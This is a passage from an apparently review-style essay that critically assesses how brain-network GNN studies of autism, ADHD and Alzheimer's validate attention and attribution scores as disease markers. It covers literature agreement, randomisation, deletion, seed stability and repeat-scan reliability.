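The most common check on the weights is agreement with earlier research, which is very hard to fail. In *Graph Attention Network-Based Detection of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Kelly, Rimal and Sainju (2026) treat regions that match earlier findings as support for their model and describe the others as novel regions that deserve further study, so no list of regions could count against the weights.

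A match with the literature shows that a marker is plausible, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. An explanation can also be faithful when the marker is implausible. One autism study in Chan and colleagues' review lists cerebrospinal fluid between the frontal lobe and the skull among its salient areas. Fluid has no neural activity, so this marker would fail any comparison with the literature. But the model may have used that signal, perhaps because it varied with head movement. If so, the explanation was faithful and exposed a flaw in the model.

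Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Information bottleneck-guided heterogeneous graph Learning for interpretable neurodevelopmental Disorder diagnosis*, measured how closely the brain regions their network selected matched those from large earlier studies. They used a pooling layer based on the information bottleneck to select the top 30 of 116 regions for autism and for ADHD. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared regions divided by the number that appear in either list, was 0.48 for autism and 0.42 for ADHD.

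The reference list for autism contains 45 regions, or 39% of the atlas, so 30 random regions would include about 12 of them and have an overlap of about 0.18. The reported figure implies about 24 matches, which is far better than chance. However, the first eight regions in the list are the eight that Li, Chen and colleagues name as the model's highest-scoring, in the same order, and the ADHD list begins with the model's seven highest-scoring regions. Li, Chen and colleagues may have sorted the lists this way after compiling them, but if the model's results influenced which regions were included, the overlap is little evidence that the model identifies disease markers.

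Li, Chen and colleagues also advise researchers who are tuning the model to check that its markers agree with established knowledge. Those who do can no longer use that agreement as independent evidence.

### What each check can show

Chan and colleagues recommend several stricter checks, most of them from general research on explanations. The table gives the main ones.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
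|---|---|---|
| Parameter randomisation: compute the scores from an untrained network | Whether the scores depend on what the network learned | Whether the learned scores rank the regions correctly |
| Deletion: remove the top regions | Whether the prediction depends on them as a group, if removing random regions has less effect | Whether the model uses a region that others can replace |
| Preservation: keep only the top regions | Whether they are enough for the same prediction | Whether the model needs them, since other sets may also be enough |
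| New seeds: retrain from different starting values | Whether the list depends on chance during training | Whether a stable list is correct |
| Label randomisation: retrain with shuffled diagnoses | Whether the scores depend on the diagnoses | Whether they reflect the disorder or something that accompanies it, such as medication |
| Post-hoc agreement: compare the scores with SHAP or integrated gradients | Whether separate procedures pick out the same regions | Which one is wrong when they differ |
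| Synthetic data: plant a known difference in simulated scans | Whether the method can find that kind of difference | Whether the differences in real patients are of that kind |

Deletion and preservation tests measure faithfulness most directly, although both can mislead if the altered graphs are unlike the training data. The other checks mostly help rule out particular errors.

Parameter randomisation would be especially useful for *A Brain Graph Foundation Model* (2025). The paper compares the average attention maps of patients and controls for autism and depression, and treats clear differences as evidence that the model captures the disorders rather than noise or quirks of the dataset. But attention weights depend on the input, so even an untrained network with random parameters will usually produce different average maps for two groups whose scans differ. The scans may differ because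 one group moved more during scanning. If an untrained copy of the model showed similar differences, the maps would be little evidence of what the model had learned.

Label randomisation checks for a different error. A large network trained on shuffled diagnoses can often memorise them, and its weights will then highlight some regions even though those diagnoses are unrelated to the scans. If a network trained on the real diagnoses highlights much the same regions, they probably aren't specific to the disorder and may instead have strong signals or many connections.

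### Stability across folds and seeds

Li, Chen and colleagues checked stability by comparing the top 30 regions across ten folds (different divisions of the data into training and test sets). Two lists shared about 73% of their regions for autism and 71% for ADHD, compared with 26% for random lists. This shows that the selection doesn't depend on a handful of people. But any two training sets shared at least three quarters of their scans, and every run used the same random seed. When Knyazev and colleagues trained pooling layers from different starting values, the quality of the scores varied widely, which a test with a fixed seed can miss. Repeating the ten folds with a few other seeds would be a simple improvement.

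The Alzheimer's study that removed high-attention edges, *Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer's Stage Assessment*, also kept only connections that appeared repeatedly across folds. It then compared the attention weights with ordinary statistics on group differences in each connection. The two matched closely for mild cognitive impairment but less well for Alzheimer's disease. A spurious difference between the groups would appear in the statistics too, so the close match does not justify the study's interpretation that the network relied on biologically meaningful features instead of spurious correlations. The match does support an association between the connections and the diagnosis, which a marker needs. The deletion test is better evidence that the network used those connections.

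*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* warns that tiny changes in a single scan's connection strengths often alter the highlighted subgraph drastically without changing the predicted diagnosis. It recommends giving each score a range of uncertainty instead of a single value. A researcher could estimate part of that range by adding a little noise to each scan and rerunning the network.

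*XAI-Refine* (2026), which describes a system for predicting age from brain scans, tests stability and faithfulness separately. The system computes post-hoc attributions for networks trained from five seeds and considers the top 1% of connections. A connection becomes a "claim" only if the results from at least four of the five seeds agree on whether strengthening it raises or lowers the predicted age. Once the list of claims is final, the system tests each one for confirmation, which is whether the procedure finds the same connection and direction again, and for faithfulness, which is whether changing the connection moves the prediction in the claimed direction.

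The four-out-of-five rule is lenient, since random directions would pass it 37.5% of the time, so much of the evidence has to come from the later tests. Fixing the claims first prevents researchers from dropping the ones that fail and presenting the rest as the original finding. The same procedure could test learned weights, except that positive weights such as attention don't indicate a direction.

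### Agreement with post-hoc methods

Kelly and colleagues compared attention with SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, in an autism classifier with seven attention layers and 116 brain regions. The two methods' top-five lists shared one region, vermis 8 of the cerebellum. Two random lists would share at least one region about 20% of the time, so this overlap is little evidence of agreement. Kelly and colleagues say the two methods measure different things and urge caution in interpreting either.

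The attention scores and the SHAP values both have problems. Shuva and colleagues scored each region by averaging the attention weights over the heads and adding up the weights on the region's edges. Such totals can depend heavily on how many connections a region has, which may explain the high attention they found on the ventricles. The top five totals were also close together, between 3.44 and 3.71. Only nine of the 116 regions had a nonzero SHAP value. It would be surprising if the other 107 had no effect at all in a network that mixes regions seven times, so the SHAP estimate probably missed small effects.

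Kelly and colleagues report an average accuracy of 88.8% over 30 random divisions of the data, well above the 76% average for autism in Chan and colleagues' review. They write that they reloaded the model for each division. If they didn't also retrain it, some of the test scans were already in its training data, which would inflate the accuracy. The 30 sets of attention weights would also all come from one network, so their average would not show whether retraining changes the ranking.

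Strong agreement between attribution methods can also be misleading. *MAC-Net* (2026) describes a network that predicts intelligence scores from brain scans and other information about each person. Three attribution methods ranked its inputs almost identically, but all three used gradients and a baseline of zero, so they could easily share the same errors. Among the covariates (background variables such as age and head movement), age ranked first for all three intelligence scores, and head movement also had a substantial attribution. The rankings may well describe the model correctly, but neither age nor head movement is a neural marker of intelligence. The paper cautions that agreement between methods does not establish biological validity.

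### The same person scanned again

A marker for an individual patient should also stay fairly stable from one scan to the next, unless the patient's condition changes. Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, tested this in a study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. They tested post-hoc attributions, not learned weights. Their model, an ordinary neural network instead of a GNN, predicted scores on two cognitive tests from correlations between 200 brain regions.

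For each person, they removed the connections of one large brain system at a time, such as the visual system, and ranked the importance of seven systems by how much the predicted score changed. They then used a rank correlation to measure how well two such rankings agreed.

| Rankings compared | First cognitive test | Second cognitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the same scan | 0.95 | 0.95 |
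| Scans of the same person at different visits | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Scans of different people | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The rankings agree almost perfectly in the first row, but much less when the person returns for another scan. The last row is a bigger problem for anyone who wants personal markers, because two different people's rankings already agree fairly well. Most of the agreement between one person's visits therefore reflects a pattern that the whole group shares, and comparing a person with themselves adds only about 0.15. That difference is unlikely to be luck, since none of 10,000 random pairings of different people produced an average agreement as high as the real pairings did.

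Something other than the attributions may explain the drop between visits. Half of the repeat scans took place more than two years after the first, and the brains of older people can change in that time. Bhat and colleagues also processed the repeat scans slightly differently from the scans they split in half. Their model explained only 5% of the variation in one test and 9% in the other, and a better model might produce rankings more specific to each person.

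Researchers could run the same comparison on attention weights or pooling scores wherever repeat scans exist, with only one run of the network per scan. Comparing different people would be particularly important for BrainGNN, because its loss includes a term that pushes patients with the same diagnosis towards the same pooling scores. Those scores could be very stable between visits and still carry almost no information about the individual patient.
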